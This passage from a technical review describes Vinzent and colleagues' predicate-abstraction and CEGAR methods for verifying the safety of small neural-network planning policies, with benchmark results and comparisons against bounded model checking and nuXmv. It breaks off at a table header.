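The decisive step was to avoid using the general-purpose solver Z3 for any query that contains the network. Running the exact test with branch and bound was only slightly slower than leaving it out.

In a separate comparison, Vinzent and colleagues switched on the selection tests and the applicability tests with the policy. These tests, especially the relaxed applicability test, could save time with long lists of predicates, but with short lists they usually took more time than they saved. A short list makes each abstract state large, so the network's inputs can vary widely, which makes each test slow. The policy is also likely to pick most labels somewhere in a large abstract state, so the tests seldom rule anything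 out.

### Run time and the number of predicates

Adding predicates makes the number of possible abstract states grow exponentially, which slows down any form of predicate abstraction. But a finer abstraction also has fewer spurious paths, so the search may reach a smaller share of these states.

When a neural network controls the system, every transition test must also account for the network's decisions, which takes the most computation when there are few predicates and the input regions are large. But the search has fewer transitions to follow, because it can skip actions the policy does not pick. This reduction is greatest when there are many predicates, because the abstract states are then small and the policy may pick only one label throughout a state. In a large abstract state, the policy usually picks almost every label somewhere.

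Together, these effects make lists of intermediate length work best. Vinzent and colleagues report that in the 8-puzzle, shorter lists make the solver calls slow, while longer ones greatly increase the number of abstract states. In the two Blocksworld benchmarks, the best lengths were 40 and 56 per cent of the full list. At those lengths, the list distinguished every arrangement of the blocks but did not yet include the failure counters.

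Transport was the hardest benchmark when the lists were short. The search took far longer on it than ordinary predicate abstraction did, and the gap closed only as the list grew.

On Racetrack, Vinzent and colleagues compared the search with ordinary predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy and follows every applicable action. Including the network made the search slower for short and medium predicate lists but faster for long ones, even though each test was harder. The car has nine possible accelerations, so when every abstract state contains a single concrete state, ordinary predicate abstraction has to follow as many as nine successors from each state, while the policy leaves only one, and this difference multiplies over several steps.

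The toy system shows the same trade-off. With three predicates and no network, the search reaches all five non-empty abstract states and tests 16 candidates. Including the network reduces this to three states and 11 candidates. Verifying a system with a neural policy can therefore take less time than verifying the same system with free choice of actions. Vinzent and colleagues caution that their result depends on the small size of their networks.

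The number of start states mattered less than the number of predicates. When Vinzent and colleagues increased the random start states from 100 to 1,000 in the 2021 Racetrack study, the run time and the number of reached abstract states rose only slightly. Different start states often share an abstract state or soon lead to the same ones, so the search does not have to repeat the work for each start state.

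### What the search proved

In Blocksworld, the search proved every abstract start state safe once the list contained all predicates except those for the failure counters. The policies could therefore never put all the blocks on the table, no matter how many moves failed. Safety thus does not depend on the counters, which had made it impossible to list every reachable state in these problems.

In the 8-puzzle, the search proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe, or 98.8 per cent. Many of the proofs needed only a shorter list of predicates. Vinzent and colleagues do not say which policy the count belongs to or whether the other 61 start states are unsafe. They probably are if the policy's choice does not depend on the failure counters. In that case, the predicates distinguish every arrangement of the tiles, and both the policy's choice and the next arrangement depend only on the current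 one, so a spurious path is unlikely. At least one of the policies was unsafe, because bounded model checking found a two-step run that takes the smallest network without counters to the forbidden position.

On Racetrack, the search proved nothing until it used every predicate, at which point the abstraction was the same as the concrete system. This is probably because a crash depends on the exact combination of position and speed. An abstract state that merges neighbouring squares or similar speeds can easily contain one combination that leads into a wall, which blocks the proof for all the others.

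### Comparison with enumeration and bounded model checking

Vinzent and colleagues compared the search with two simpler methods. One of them, explicit enumeration, follows the policy from every start state and lists the states it reaches. It verified each Racetrack policy in less than a second but ran out of memory on every other benchmark. Racetrack therefore does not need abstraction, and they dropped it from their experiments in 2023.

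The other method, bounded model checking, looked for unsafe runs of increasing length. The table gives the results for networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer, in that order. A dash means that the program found no unsafe run within 12 hours:

| Benchmark | Steps in shortest unsafe run | Seconds to find it | Longest run checked, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 3, 3, 3 | 36.9, 40.1, 316.5 | 12, 11, 7 |
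| 6 blocks, with counters | –, –, – | –, –, – | 6, 5, 4 |
| 8 blocks, without counters | –, –, – | –, –, – | 5, 5, 4 |
| 8-puzzle, without counters | 2, –, – | 72.8, –, – | 7, 3, 0 |
| 8-puzzle, with counters | –, –, – | –, –, – | 3, 3, 0 |
| Transport | 1, 1, – | 57.0, 20,548, – | 2, 1, 0 |

Bounded model checking found real faults that the forward search could have flagged only as possible. In Transport, the two smaller networks can break the rule in their first step. The start condition allows the truck to start next to the bridge with more than one package on board, and the policy then drives it onto the bridge. Finding this single step took 5.7 hours for the network with 32 neurons per layer.

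The method was of little use for proving safety. In Blocksworld it covered at most six steps, while the forward search covered runs of any length. The number of steps fell as the networks grew, and for three of the largest networks the program could not finish checking a single step.

These three failures also show that the comparison reflects more than the effect of abstraction. A formula for one step contains one copy of the network, just like a transition test, so the length of the run cannot be the cause. The bounded model checking program used Z3, the solver that had also made the simplest version of the forward search almost useless, and it had to handle all start states at once. Part of the gap between the two methods may come from the solver, and a version built on Marabou might have done better. Vinzent and colleagues later described this baseline as a simple implementation.

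The comparison also leaves out the work of choosing the predicates. The forward search did well at the best point of each list, but elsewhere it was very slow and often ran out of time. In Blocksworld, someone who knows the problem could guess that the failure counters are irrelevant to safety, but a similar guess may not be possible for other systems. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, list several limits of the method, including its need for a formal model of the system and full access to the network's weights. They consider it more important that the user must supply the predicates, because this adds considerably to the effort of verification.

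## Finding the predicates automatically, 2023

The 2022 forward search needed a hand-written list of predicates, and it was fast only when the list was about the right length. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues put the search inside a CEGAR loop that builds the list automatically. The loop starts with no predicates and adds some whenever the search finds a spurious path.

It was unclear beforehand whether this would be practical. Verification with short predicate lists had been slow in 2022, and a loop that starts with an empty list has to try short lists before it reaches a good one.

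### Why a path can fail

The witnesses of successive transitions on an abstract path need not belong to the same run. Suppose a run follows the path as far as a state s in the abstract state A, and the path continues with dec. The witness w for that transition also lies in A, but may differ from s.

The path can fail at s because the system lacks the transition. For example, the guard of dec holds in w but may not hold in s. This can happen in any predicate abstraction, with or without a network.

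The path can also fail because the policy picks another action. In that case dec could take s to the next abstract state, but the policy picks wait in s and dec only in w. Vinzent and colleagues call this policy-induced spuriousness.

In *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, a 2022 workshop paper with an early version of the loop, Vinzent and Hoffmann approximate the condition "the network picks dec" with predicates that compare one variable with a constant. They decided against treating the condition itself as part of the guard and adding it to the list of predicates, because every such predicate puts another copy of the network into the transition tests, and solvers soon fail on formulas with several copies.

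### One round of refinement

The refinement step receives the abstract start state of the path and the sequence of operators along it. It ignores the abstract states in between. Several abstract paths may use the same operators, so working with the operators alone can rule out more than one path at once. The step works like this:

1. Ask Z3 whether the system could apply the first operator from some start state in the abstract start state, then the first two, and so on. For the whole sequence, the final state must also be unsafe. These queries leave out the network, so they are cheap.
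2. If one of these checks fails, take the constraint responsible, which is either a guard or the unsafe condition. Add it to the list together with its weakest preconditions along the operators before it, and search again.
3. If all the checks succeed, Z3 returns one concrete run. Evaluate the network on each state of this candidate run.
4. If the network picks the required label every time, the run is real and the policy is unsafe.
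5. Otherwise, take the first state s in which it picks another label. Add predicates that separate s from other states, together with their weakest preconditions, and search again.

The weakest preconditions let the abstraction track a condition along the whole path. If the list contains x ≤ 1 but not x ≤ 2, the abstraction cannot separate the states that lead to x ≤ 1 after one dec from those that do not.

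A refinement in step 2 does not always remove the faulty path in a single round, because the same operators may still fail at an earlier point. Vinzent and Hoffmann considered also carrying along the guards of the earlier operators, which would remove the path in one round. In preliminary experiments, this added many irrelevant predicates and made the tool much slower.

### Two ways to separate states

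For step 5, Vinzent and colleagues propose two methods. Concretization exclusion separates s from every other state. For each variable v it adds two predicates, where s(v) is the value of v in s:

- v ≤ s(v) − 1
- v ≥ s(v) + 1

Only s makes all of them false. A system with ten variables gets up to 20 new predicates from one failed state, not counting the weakest preconditions.

Witness splitting separates s only from the witness w, in which the network does pick the required label. It adds at most one predicate per variable, and none for variables that have the same value in both states:

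- v < w(v) if s(v) is smaller than w(v)
- v > w(v) if s(v) is larger than w(v)

These predicates are true in s and false in w. They are a guess at the network's decision boundary, which separates the states where the network picks the label from those where it does not. The boundary must lie somewhere between s and w, and witness splitting places its guess right beside w.

### The loop on the toy system

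Let the toy system start at x = 5 and y = 2, and let the unsafe condition be x ≤ 1. The policy is safe, because the network lowers x to 2 and then waits. With witness splitting, the loop can find this out in six searches:

| Search | Path found | Why it fails | New predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no steps | x is 5 at the start | x ≤ 1 |
| 2 | one dec | x is 4 after one dec | x ≤ 2 |
| 3 | two decs | x is 3 after two decs | x ≤ 3 |
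| 4 | three decs | x is 2 after three decs | x ≤ 4 |
| 5 | four decs | the network waits at (2, 2) | y > 1 |
| 6 | none | | |

In the first search, a single abstract state contains all 36 states, including the start state and the unsafe ones, so the path to an unsafe abstract state has no steps. The check fails because the start state, (5, 2), is not unsafe, and the unsafe condition becomes the first predicate. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) later extended the method to systems with probabilities in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. They put the unsafe condition on the list of predicates from the start, which avoids this round.

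The next three refinements add the weakest preconditions of x ≤ 1 under one, two and three applications of dec. These preconditions depend only on how dec changes x. The abstraction then distinguishes x = 5, 4, 3 and 2 from x ≤ 1.

In the fifth search, the path consists of four decs, which could take the system from (5, 2) to (1, 2). The refinement step therefore evaluates the network on the candidate run. The network picks dec at (5, 2), (4, 2) and (3, 2), but wait at (2, 2). The abstract transition from x = 2 to x ≤ 1 exists because the network would pick dec at (2, 1) or (2, 0).

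Suppose the solver returns (2, 1) as the witness. The failed state has y = 2 and the witness has y = 1, so witness splitting adds y > 1. Since dec leaves y unchanged, the weakest preconditions are the same predicate. The sixth search starts at x = 5 with y > 1 and reaches x = 4, 3 and 2, always with y > 1. With x = 2 and y > 1, the network never picks dec, so the search ends without reaching an unsafe state, which completes the proof with five predicates.

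If the witness is (2, 0), the new predicate is y > 0. The abstract state with x = 2 and y > 0 still contains (2, 1), so the path of four decs remains and fails at (2, 2) again. This time the only possible witness is (2, 1), which gives y > 1. The proof needs one more round and one more predicate only because the solver returned a different solution.

Concretization exclusion does not depend on the witness. For the state (2, 2) it adds x ≤ 1, x ≥ 3, y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 3. The list already makes the distinctions in x, and y ≤ 1 is the negation of y > 1, so the next search always completes the proof. The proof does not need y ≥ 3.

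The loop can also finish much sooner. With the start condition x = 5 and the unsafe condition x ≤ y − 1, the first refinement adds the predicate x ≤ y − 1, which alone is enough for the second search to prove the policy safe.

### Why one candidate run per round is enough

The check in step 3 tests only one run. If the network does not follow that run, it might still follow another run with the same operators. Suppose the toy system starts at x = 5 with any y, and the unsafe condition is again x ≤ 1. The policy is now unsafe, because from (5, 1) the network picks dec four times. But the Z3 query does not encode the network, so Z3 may return the candidate run from (5, 2), which fails the check at (2, 2).

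An exact check would have to determine whether any start state leads to an unsafe state under the policy. As in bounded model checking, its formula would contain one copy of the network per step. Vinzent and colleagues avoid such formulas and rely on later rounds to correct the mistake. In the example, the witness (2, 1) again gives the predicate y > 1, which splits the start states into two groups. No abstract path leads from the group with y > 1 to an unsafe state. The next path therefore begins in the group with y ≤ 1, where both possible candidates, (5, 0) and (5, 1), start real unsafe runs.

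They prove that the loop always ends after finitely many rounds, either with a real unsafe run or with a list of predicates for which no abstract unsafe path exists. The proof shows that every refinement separates at least two states that the old predicates grouped together.

Let s₀, …, sᵢ be the candidate run up to the point of failure, and let w₀, …, wᵢ be the witnesses along the abstract path. Applying the operator of step j to wⱼ gives a state wⱼ′ in the same abstract state as wⱼ₊₁, though wⱼ′ and wⱼ₊₁ may differ. Let p be the condition that the refinement adds, and let pⱼ be its weakest precondition at step j, so that pᵢ is p. The condition p is chosen to have different truth values in sᵢ and wᵢ.

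Now suppose that the refinement separates no two states that belonged together before. Each pⱼ then has the same value throughout every old abstract state, and the following two chains of equations hold:

p₀(s₀) = p₁(s₁) = … = pᵢ(sᵢ)

p₀(w₀) = p₁(w₀′) = p₁(w₁) = … = pᵢ(wᵢ)

Both s₀ and w₀ lie in the abstract start state, so p₀(s₀) = p₀(w₀). Then p has the same value in sᵢ and wᵢ, which contradicts the choice of p. So the refinement must have separated two states, either at the start or at one of the jumps from wⱼ′ to wⱼ₊₁.

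A system with finitely many states allows only finitely many such separations. The toy system has 36 states, so it allows at most 35 refinements, and the example needed five. For a system with billions of states, the theorem still guarantees an answer but gives no useful limit on the time.

The proof also shows why step 1 accepts only start states from the path's own abstract start state. If s₀ came from a different abstract start state, the old predicates would already separate it from w₀, and the refinement might have no effect.

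### Faster searches

The plain loop builds a whole abstract graph in every round and then discards it. Vinzent and colleagues reduce this waste in two ways.

In every round but the last, the loop needs only one path to an unsafe abstract state, so the search can stop as soon as it finds one. To find one quickly, it uses greedy best-first search, which here expands the abstract state with the smallest Hamming distance to the unsafe condition first. This distance is the number of predicates whose value in the abstract state differs from the value the unsafe condition requires, ignoring predicates that the condition does not constrain.

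In the toy system, if x ≤ 1 is true, then x ≤ 2, x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4 must also be true. All four predicates are false in the abstract state with x = 5, so its distance is 4. The distance is 2 at x = 3 and 1 at x = 2. The predicate y > 1 does not count, since an unsafe state can have any y. The search therefore gives priority to states with a low x. If the policy is safe, the final search still has to expand every reachable abstract state, whatever the order.

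Heuristic search is common in automated planning, but Vinzent and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it in a CEGAR loop for verification.

The loop also keeps the results of earlier transition tests, as lazy abstraction had done for C programs. A refinement divides abstract states into smaller ones. If no transition led from A to B, none can lead from a part of A to a part of B, so the search can skip those tests. If a transition did exist, its witness may still prove a transition between two of the parts. For example, the witness (2, 1) shows that dec leads from x = 2 to x ≤ 1. After the refinement with y > 1, both (2, 1) and its successor (1, 1) lie on the side with y ≤ 1, so the transition on that side needs no new test. On the side with y > 1, the search has to run the test again and finds no solution.

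### Results on 27 problems

Vinzent and colleagues tested the loop on all the 2022 benchmarks except Racetrack. This gave 27 instances: nine problems, each with networks of 16, 32 and 64 neurons per hidden layer. Each verification run again had 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. With witness splitting, the loop proved 14 policies safe, found real unsafe runs for 6 and left 7 undecided.

The table gives a selection. "Counters" refers to the failure counters that some policies take as inputs. The last column gives the number of rounds in which the network's choice made the path fail.

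| Problem | Neurons per layer | Result | Time | Predicates | Rounds | Due to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, no counters | 16 | safe | 8.6 s | 19 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 blocks, counters | 64 | safe | 7.0 h | 29 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 blocks, no counters | 64 | safe | 1.6 h | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| 6 blocks, counters | 32 | safe | 22 min | 42 | 17 | 5 |
| 8 blocks, no counters | 16 | safe | 8.1 h | 64 | 32 | 7 |
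| 8-puzzle, no counters | 64 | safe | 11.7 h | 128 | 66 | 12 |
| 8 blocks, counters | 16 | unsafe | 169 s | 63 | 13 | 8 |
| 8-puzzle, counters | 16 | unsafe | 2.2 h | 87 | 30 | 15 |
| Transport | 32 | unsafe | 64 s | 39 | 22 | 20 |

The loop decided all nine instances with the smallest networks. Of the seven instances it left undecided, three had networks with 32 neurons per layer and four had networks with 64. For eight blocks without counters, the loop with the largest network completed only five rounds in 12 hours and collected 14 predicates. Starting with an empty list is risky because a large network can make even the first few searches too slow. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at about 80 predicates, although two proofs for the 8-puzzle used more than 120.

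On these problems, the loop found only predicates that compare one variable with a constant, so Vinzent and Hoffmann could measure its lists against the full list of such predicates. The safety proofs for six and eight blocks used 28 to 44 per cent of the full list, while the best hand-made lists of 2022 for Blocksworld contained 40 and 56 per cent. For four blocks without counters, 10 or 11 per cent was enough. But the two proofs for the 8-puzzle used 90 and 93 per cent, so abstraction saved little because the loop had to distinguish almost every value of every variable.

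Most rounds outside Transport dealt with transitions that the system lacks, as in the toy example. This is expected when the list starts empty, because the loop first needs predicates that describe what the operators do. In Transport with 32 neurons per layer, 20 of 22 rounds were due to the policy, even though the unsafe run has only one step. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the loop tried one start state after another until it found one from which the network really drives onto the bridge overloaded.

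The loop stops at the first unsafe run. Like the 2022 search, it could set aside that run's start state and keep refining to prove other start states safe, but the 2023 experiments did not include this.

### What each part contributed

Concretization exclusion decided 17 instances, compared with 20 for witness splitting. It was faster on 11 of them, mostly small ones, where isolating a state adds few predicates and saves rounds. On larger problems, the unnecessary predicates can greatly increase the running time. For six blocks with counters and 16 neurons per layer, concretization exclusion took 7.6 hours and witness splitting took 40 minutes.

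Heuristic search made the largest difference. Without it, witness splitting decided 13 instances instead of 20, and the time for the unsafe policy with eight blocks rose from 169 seconds to 8 hours. The exception was Transport, where the unsafe condition is a single flag that the model sets when the truck crosses with too many packages. The Hamming distance is therefore 0 in unsafe states and 1 everywhere else, and Vinzent and Hoffmann call it completely useless for Transport.

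Reusing earlier test results saved time in 17 of the 20 decided instances, but usually not much. For eight blocks without counters, however, the loop was faster when it did not reuse results, taking 5.6 hours instead of 8.1. For four blocks with counters and 32 neurons per layer, it took 84 minutes and 18 rounds without reuse, and 10 minutes and 11 rounds with it. The saved tests alone cannot explain such differences. Reuse also changes which witnesses the loop works with, and witness splitting derives its predicates from them. In the toy system, the witnesses (2, 1) and (2, 0) likewise led to different proofs.

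### Comparison with nuXmv

Instead of the simple bounded model checker of 2022, Vinzent and colleagues now used nuXmv for comparison, an established model checker with many algorithms. It has no special support for neural networks, so they wrote the policy as ordinary constraints in its input language. They tried six algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it works | Instances decided |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | bounded model checking | 5 |
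| SBMC | a variant of bounded model checking that can also prove safety | 6 |
| Cone of influence | a refinement loop that keeps only some variables and adds more as needed | 6 |
| Implicit predicate abstraction | a refinement loop with k-induction that never builds the abstract graph | 1 |
| Explicit predicate abstraction | a refinement loop that builds the abstract graph | 0 |
| IC3 | a search for conditions that every step preserves | 0 |

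All the decided instances were unsafe policies. Every algorithm except BMC can prove safety in principle, but none did so within 12 hours, not even for the four-block policy that witness splitting verified in 8.6 seconds.

The likely reason is that nuXmv handles the network's ReLU cases like any other constraint. Explicit predicate abstraction, the method most similar to the 2023 loop, decided no instances. This suggests that the loop succeeds more because of its transition tests with Marabou and its predicates that leave out the network than because of abstraction itself. The comparison shows that general-purpose tools are a poor choice for this task, but it does not include other tools made for neural controllers.

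In the 2022 workshop paper, Vinzent and Hoffmann extended their bounded model checker with a test that can prove safety. The test succeeds if no run of at most n steps is unsafe and every run of n + 1 steps repeats a state, because longer runs then cannot reach any new states. In the toy system, the policy can make at most five steps without repeating a state, from (5, 0) to (0, 0). In the benchmarks, such runs can be far longer, and the checker never reached a length at which the test succeeded. Marabou could not solve these formulas directly, because it had no built-in way to express the choice of a label when a formula contains several copies of a network.

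For finding unsafe runs, nuXmv was sometimes the better tool. The table gives times in seconds, and a dash means that the algorithm did not finish:

| Unsafe policy | Steps | Witness splitting | BMC | SBMC | Cone of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, no counters, 16 neurons | 2 | 281 | 17 | 38 | 27 |
| 8 blocks, counters, 16 neurons | 2 | 169 | 11 | 8 | 25 |
| 8-puzzle, counters, 16 neurons | 4 | 8,039 | 4,610 | 811 | 2,741 |
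| Transport, 16 neurons | 1 | 1.3 | 246 | 2,283 | 2,194 |
| Transport, 32 neurons | 1 | 64 | 1,500 | 38,549 | 43,190 |
| Transport, 64 neurons | 1 | 1.4 | – | 16 | 112 |

In the first three rows, the best nuXmv algorithm was 10 to 22 times as fast as witness splitting. The unsafe runs have at most four steps, so a formula needs only a few copies of a small network, whereas the loop first has to build a list of 50 or more predicates.

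In Transport, witness splitting was 11 to 189 times as fast as the best algorithm in nuXmv. In 2022, bounded model checking had found no fault in the largest Transport network within 12 hours. The loop found in 1.4 seconds that this network, too, can break the rule in its first step. Someone with an untested policy could run both tools in parallel, since bounded model checking finds some short unsafe runs sooner and the loop can also prove that no unsafe run exists.

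### Predicates based on the network's decisions

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable whose value differs between the failed state and the witness, whether or not the variable affects the network. Suppose the toy system had a third variable c that the network ignores, with c = 7 in the failed state and c = 0 in the witness. Witness splitting would add c > 0 along with y > 1, and every later search would needlessly treat c > 0 and c ≤ 0 as separate cases.

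In a workshop paper from the same year, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to leave such variables out. They adapted VeriX, a method that explains the decisions of image classifiers by finding the pixels that matter. Their version starts at the witness w and moves variables towards their values in the failed state s. Each variable may move at most a fraction ε of the distance, where ε is between 0 and 1. A set of variables is irrelevant for a given ε if no such movement of its variables changes the network's decision while all other variables stay fixed.

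The algorithm goes through the variables one by one. It adds each variable to the irrelevant set if Marabou confirms that the enlarged set is still irrelevant, and otherwise counts it as relevant. The order matters, because an early addition can prevent later ones. The algorithm therefore begins with the variables to which the network seems least sensitive. It estimates the sensitivity to v by setting v to its upper and its lower bound in the witness and adding up how much the outputs differ:

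sens(v) = Σₗ |outputₗ(w with v at its upper bound) − outputₗ(w with v at its lower bound)|

A binary search finds, to within 0.05, the smallest ε for which at least one variable is relevant. Only the relevant variables then get a predicate. The completeness proof still holds because one predicate separating s from w is enough. The extra queries take little time compared with the transition tests.

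Vinzent and colleagues also varied where the new predicate divides the interval between w and s. The original method divides it right beside the witness w, where the network's decision is known. If the decision boundary lies much further towards s, the loop may need many rounds to approach it. As alternatives, they tried dividing the interval in the middle or at the fraction ε, an estimate of where the boundary lies.

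The experiments ran seven configurations on 18 instances from Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, with ten random seeds for each. Sixteen of the instances were decided by at least one configuration. Configurations with the adapted VeriX were fastest on seven of these, configurations that used all variables on five, the one that took the most sensitive variable on three, and the one that chose variables and dividing points at random on one. On nine instances, every configuration, including the random one, had an average time of the same order of magnitude as the best. The authors describe the results as highly inconclusive, though the original dividing point beside the witness did somewhat better than the alternatives.

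The selection added fewer predicates per round, as intended, but the loop needed more rounds. For six blocks without counters and 16 neurons per layer, the predicates from policy-induced refinements fell from 18 to 10 on average, while the number of rounds rose from 21 to 30. The final list had 38 predicates either way, because refinements for missing transitions supplied the rest. These problems seem to need most of their predicates anyway, so there was little to save. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are too small to show the benefit of a better choice.

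The running time varied widely with the seed. For every configuration, the standard deviation was of the same order as the average on at least half of the 16 decided instances. The main 2023 experiments proved the 8-puzzle policy with 64 neurons per layer safe in 11.7 hours, but the original method ran out of time on it with at least five of the ten seeds. Vinzent and Hoffmann reran the 2023 method for a 2024 paper, with the same time and memory limits. This time the 8-puzzle policy remained undecided, and the policy for six blocks without counters and 64 neurons per layer took 10 minutes instead of 1.6 hours. Single running times are therefore a weak basis for comparing two versions of the loop, and a policy left undecided after 12 hours might be decided with another seed.

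Describing the decision boundary precisely remained an open problem. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that can run in any direction, and predicates on single variables can only approximate a slanted piece in steps. For the toy network, one predicate that combines both variables, x ≥ y + 1, describes the boundary exactly. Vinzent and Hoffmann had already named predicates of other forms as future work in 2022. Vinzent and colleagues suggest looking for the nearest state on the other side of the boundary and using it to place the predicate. Researchers use the same kind of search to study inputs that mislead image classifiers.

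## Policies limited to applicable actions, 2024

In the 2022 and 2023 experiments, a policy could pick any action in any state, even one whose guard did not hold. Such a choice stops the run, and a stopped run can no longer become unsafe, so a policy can pass verification by getting stuck. Vinzent and Hoffmann call this stalling. In 2024 they extended the method to policies that choose only among applicable actions, a restriction known as applicability filtering.

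An 8-puzzle policy that ignores the failure counters and has 32 neurons per hidden layer is safe without the filter but can reach an unsafe state with it. The larger network for this problem, with 64 neurons per layer, is also unsafe with the filter, although Vinzent and colleagues proved it safe without the filter in 2023. Each unsafe run must pass through a state where the unfiltered policy would have picked an inapplicable action, because otherwise the unfiltered policy could follow the same run. Both safety proofs were correct, but they depended on the unfiltered policies getting stuck in such states.

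Jain and colleagues later reported that the 8-puzzle policies never reach the goal. They could not train a reasonable policy for the puzzle and left it out of their experiments. Their report shows that a policy can pass a safety check without ever reaching the goal, but not how often these policies stall, since a policy can also miss the goal by moving in circles. Without the filter, the 2022 search proved 98.8 per cent of the 8-puzzle's abstract start states safe, so stalling may account for part of that figure.

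### The filtered policy

A label is applicable in a state if the state satisfies the guard of at least one operator with that label. The filtered policy picks the applicable label with the highest output. If no label is applicable, it picks a special label that has no operators, and the run stops. A filtered run can therefore stop only in a state where the system allows no action.

Developers often use such a filter because it makes training easier. Without it, the network has to learn which actions are applicable in each state as well as which are good.

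The toy system shows the difference between the filtered and unfiltered policies if wait gets the guard x ≥ 3. The start condition is x = 5, and the unsafe condition is x ≤ y − 1. From (5, 2), the network picks dec three times and reaches (2, 2), where its output is 0 for dec and 0.5 for wait. The unfiltered policy picks wait, which is not applicable, so the run stops in a safe state. The filtered policy has to pick dec and moves to (1, 2), which is unsafe. With the filter, the start state (5, 1) leads to an unsafe state in the same way. Without the filter, all six start states are safe.

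Verification should use the same rule as the deployed program. If the program has no filter, a stalled run is real behaviour and the unfiltered verdict is correct, but that verdict must be read together with evidence that the policy accomplishes its task.

### A comparison with an alternative

Without the filter, the transition test for a label l requires output(l) > output(k) for every other label k. With the filter, l does not have to beat a label that is not applicable, so each comparison becomes:

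output(l) > output(k), or no operator with label k has a guard that holds

The test needs no extra constraint for l itself, because it already contains the guard of an operator labeled l. In the changed toy system, the condition for dec is "h > 0.5 or x ≤ 2". The test for a dec transition from x ≥ y to x < y now has the solution (2, 2), so the graph contains the unsafe step.

For larger systems, the new "or" requires a very large encoding. The solver Marabou accepts a disjunction only as a list of alternatives, each of which is a set of linear constraints joined by "and". Suppose label k has three operators, each with a guard of four conditions. The label is inapplicable if every operator fails at least one of its conditions. Each alternative therefore specifies one failed condition per operator, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The comparison of outputs adds one more alternative,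 for a total of 65. With ten such operators, there would be more than a million. In general, r operators with m conditions each give mʳ + 1 alternatives, and the test needs one such disjunction for every label other than l.

### One disjunction per operator

Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid the long list by writing a separate disjunction for each operator:

output(l) > output(k), or one of this operator's conditions fails

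The example then has three disjunctions with five alternatives each, and ten operators would need ten disjunctions of the same size.

The two forms are equivalent by the distributive law. Let A stand for the comparison of outputs and Fᵢ for "operator i fails at least one condition". Then

A ∨ (F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ F₃) = (A ∨ F₁) ∧ (A ∨ F₂) ∧ (A ∨ F₃)

If A is true, both sides are true. If A is false, both sides require all three operators to fail.

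After the split, the solver no longer has to store every combination of alternatives in advance. Three disjunctions with five alternatives each still allow 125 combinations, but the solver can choose an alternative from one disjunction at a time, and a contradiction between two choices rules out every combination that contains both.

### Shared slack variables

Marabou rewrites each disjunction so that its alternatives contain only bounds on single variables. For a constraint such as x − y ≥ 3, it introduces a slack variable a, adds the equation x − y + a = 3 to the whole problem, and replaces the constraint in the disjunction with a ≤ 0. Originally, it added a new variable and equation for every such constraint, even if the same constraint appeared several times.

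The second improvement uses one slack variable for all constraints with the same left-hand side. For x − y, the shared equation is x − y + a = 0. The constraint x − y ≥ 3 then becomes a ≤ −3, and x − y ≥ 1 becomes a ≤ −1. Sharing the variable matters more after the split by operator, because the split repeats the comparison of outputs in every disjunction. In the example with three operators, the three copies of the comparison share one slack variable.

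### Constraints that are already decided

The other two improvements remove alternatives from a disjunction when the rest of the test already determines whether they hold. An alternative that cannot hold can be deleted. If an alternative always holds, the whole disjunction can be removed. If only one alternative remains, it becomes an ordinary constraint, and if none remains, the transition does not exist.

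Some such facts come from the applicability test that the forward search already runs for each operator in an abstract state. If the test fails, no concrete state in the abstract state satisfies the operator's guard, so the encoding can drop that operator's disjunction from every transition test that starts there. If all operators with label k fail, the encoding does not need to compare the outputs for l and k. In the changed toy system, wait is not applicable in the abstract state x ≤ 2. The test for dec then contains no comparison of outputs, so the network no longer affects the result.

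The other source is the bounds on the variables. Many predicates compare one variable with a constant, so an abstract state often restricts variables to short intervals, and Marabou also derives bounds on the network's outputs. Reluplex's formula for weighted sums uses these bounds to compute the smallest and largest values a linear expression can take. A constraint that requires the expression to be at least c always holds if the smallest value is at least c, and never holds if the largest is below c. In the changed toy system, for example, the alternative x ≤ 2 is impossible in the abstract state x ≥ 3, so the condition for dec simplifies to h > 0.5, the same as without the filter.

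Marabou already checked bounds on single variables in this way, and Vinzent and Hoffmann kept that check enabled in their baseline. Their method adds a check for constraints with several variables.

### Runs that end at the goal

Vinzent and Hoffmann also changed the definition of safety. The earlier definition covers everything a policy does, even after it reaches the goal. But in practice these policies stop at the goal, as their training episodes did, so an unsafe state that a run could enter only after passing the goal is irrelevant.

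The new definition is a reach-avoid property, which has a goal condition G as well as start and unsafe conditions. A policy violates it if some run leads from a start state to an unsafe state without passing through a goal state. The encoding adds "not G" to every guard and to the unsafe condition. No operator is then applicable in a goal state, so the rest of the algorithm can stay the same.

G is a list of conditions joined by "and", so "not G" is another disjunction, true when at least one condition fails. The same simplifications apply to it. If a query shows that an abstract state contains no goal state, "not G" holds throughout that abstract state, and the encoding can drop "not G".

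The definitions differ on states that satisfy both the goal and the unsafe condition. Jain and colleagues count reaching such a state as a violation, whereas Vinzent and Hoffmann do not. The two definitions agree if the goal condition excludes all unsafe states.

Despite its name, a reach-avoid property of this kind does not require the policy to reach the goal. In the changed toy system, let the goal be x ≤ 3. The filtered run from (5, 2) now ends at (3, 2), before it becomes unsafe, and all six start states are safe. But from (5, 5) the policy waits forever at x = 5. As Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues note in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), a safe policy can avoid both the goal and the unsafe states by cycling. In their experiments, one neural policy for driving a truck along icy roads never reached the goal in simulation and failed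 in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. Filtering therefore rules out only one way for a policy to be safe without being useful. Vinzent and Hoffmann leave proving that the policy eventually reaches its goal to future work.

### What each improvement contributed

The experiments used the 27 instances from 2023, again with 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory for each run. All the configurations below include the filter and the reach-avoid property. The last column gives the time for the policy with 16 neurons per layer that restacks four blocks and takes the failure counters as inputs:

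| Improvements in use | Instances decided | Time for the four-block policy |
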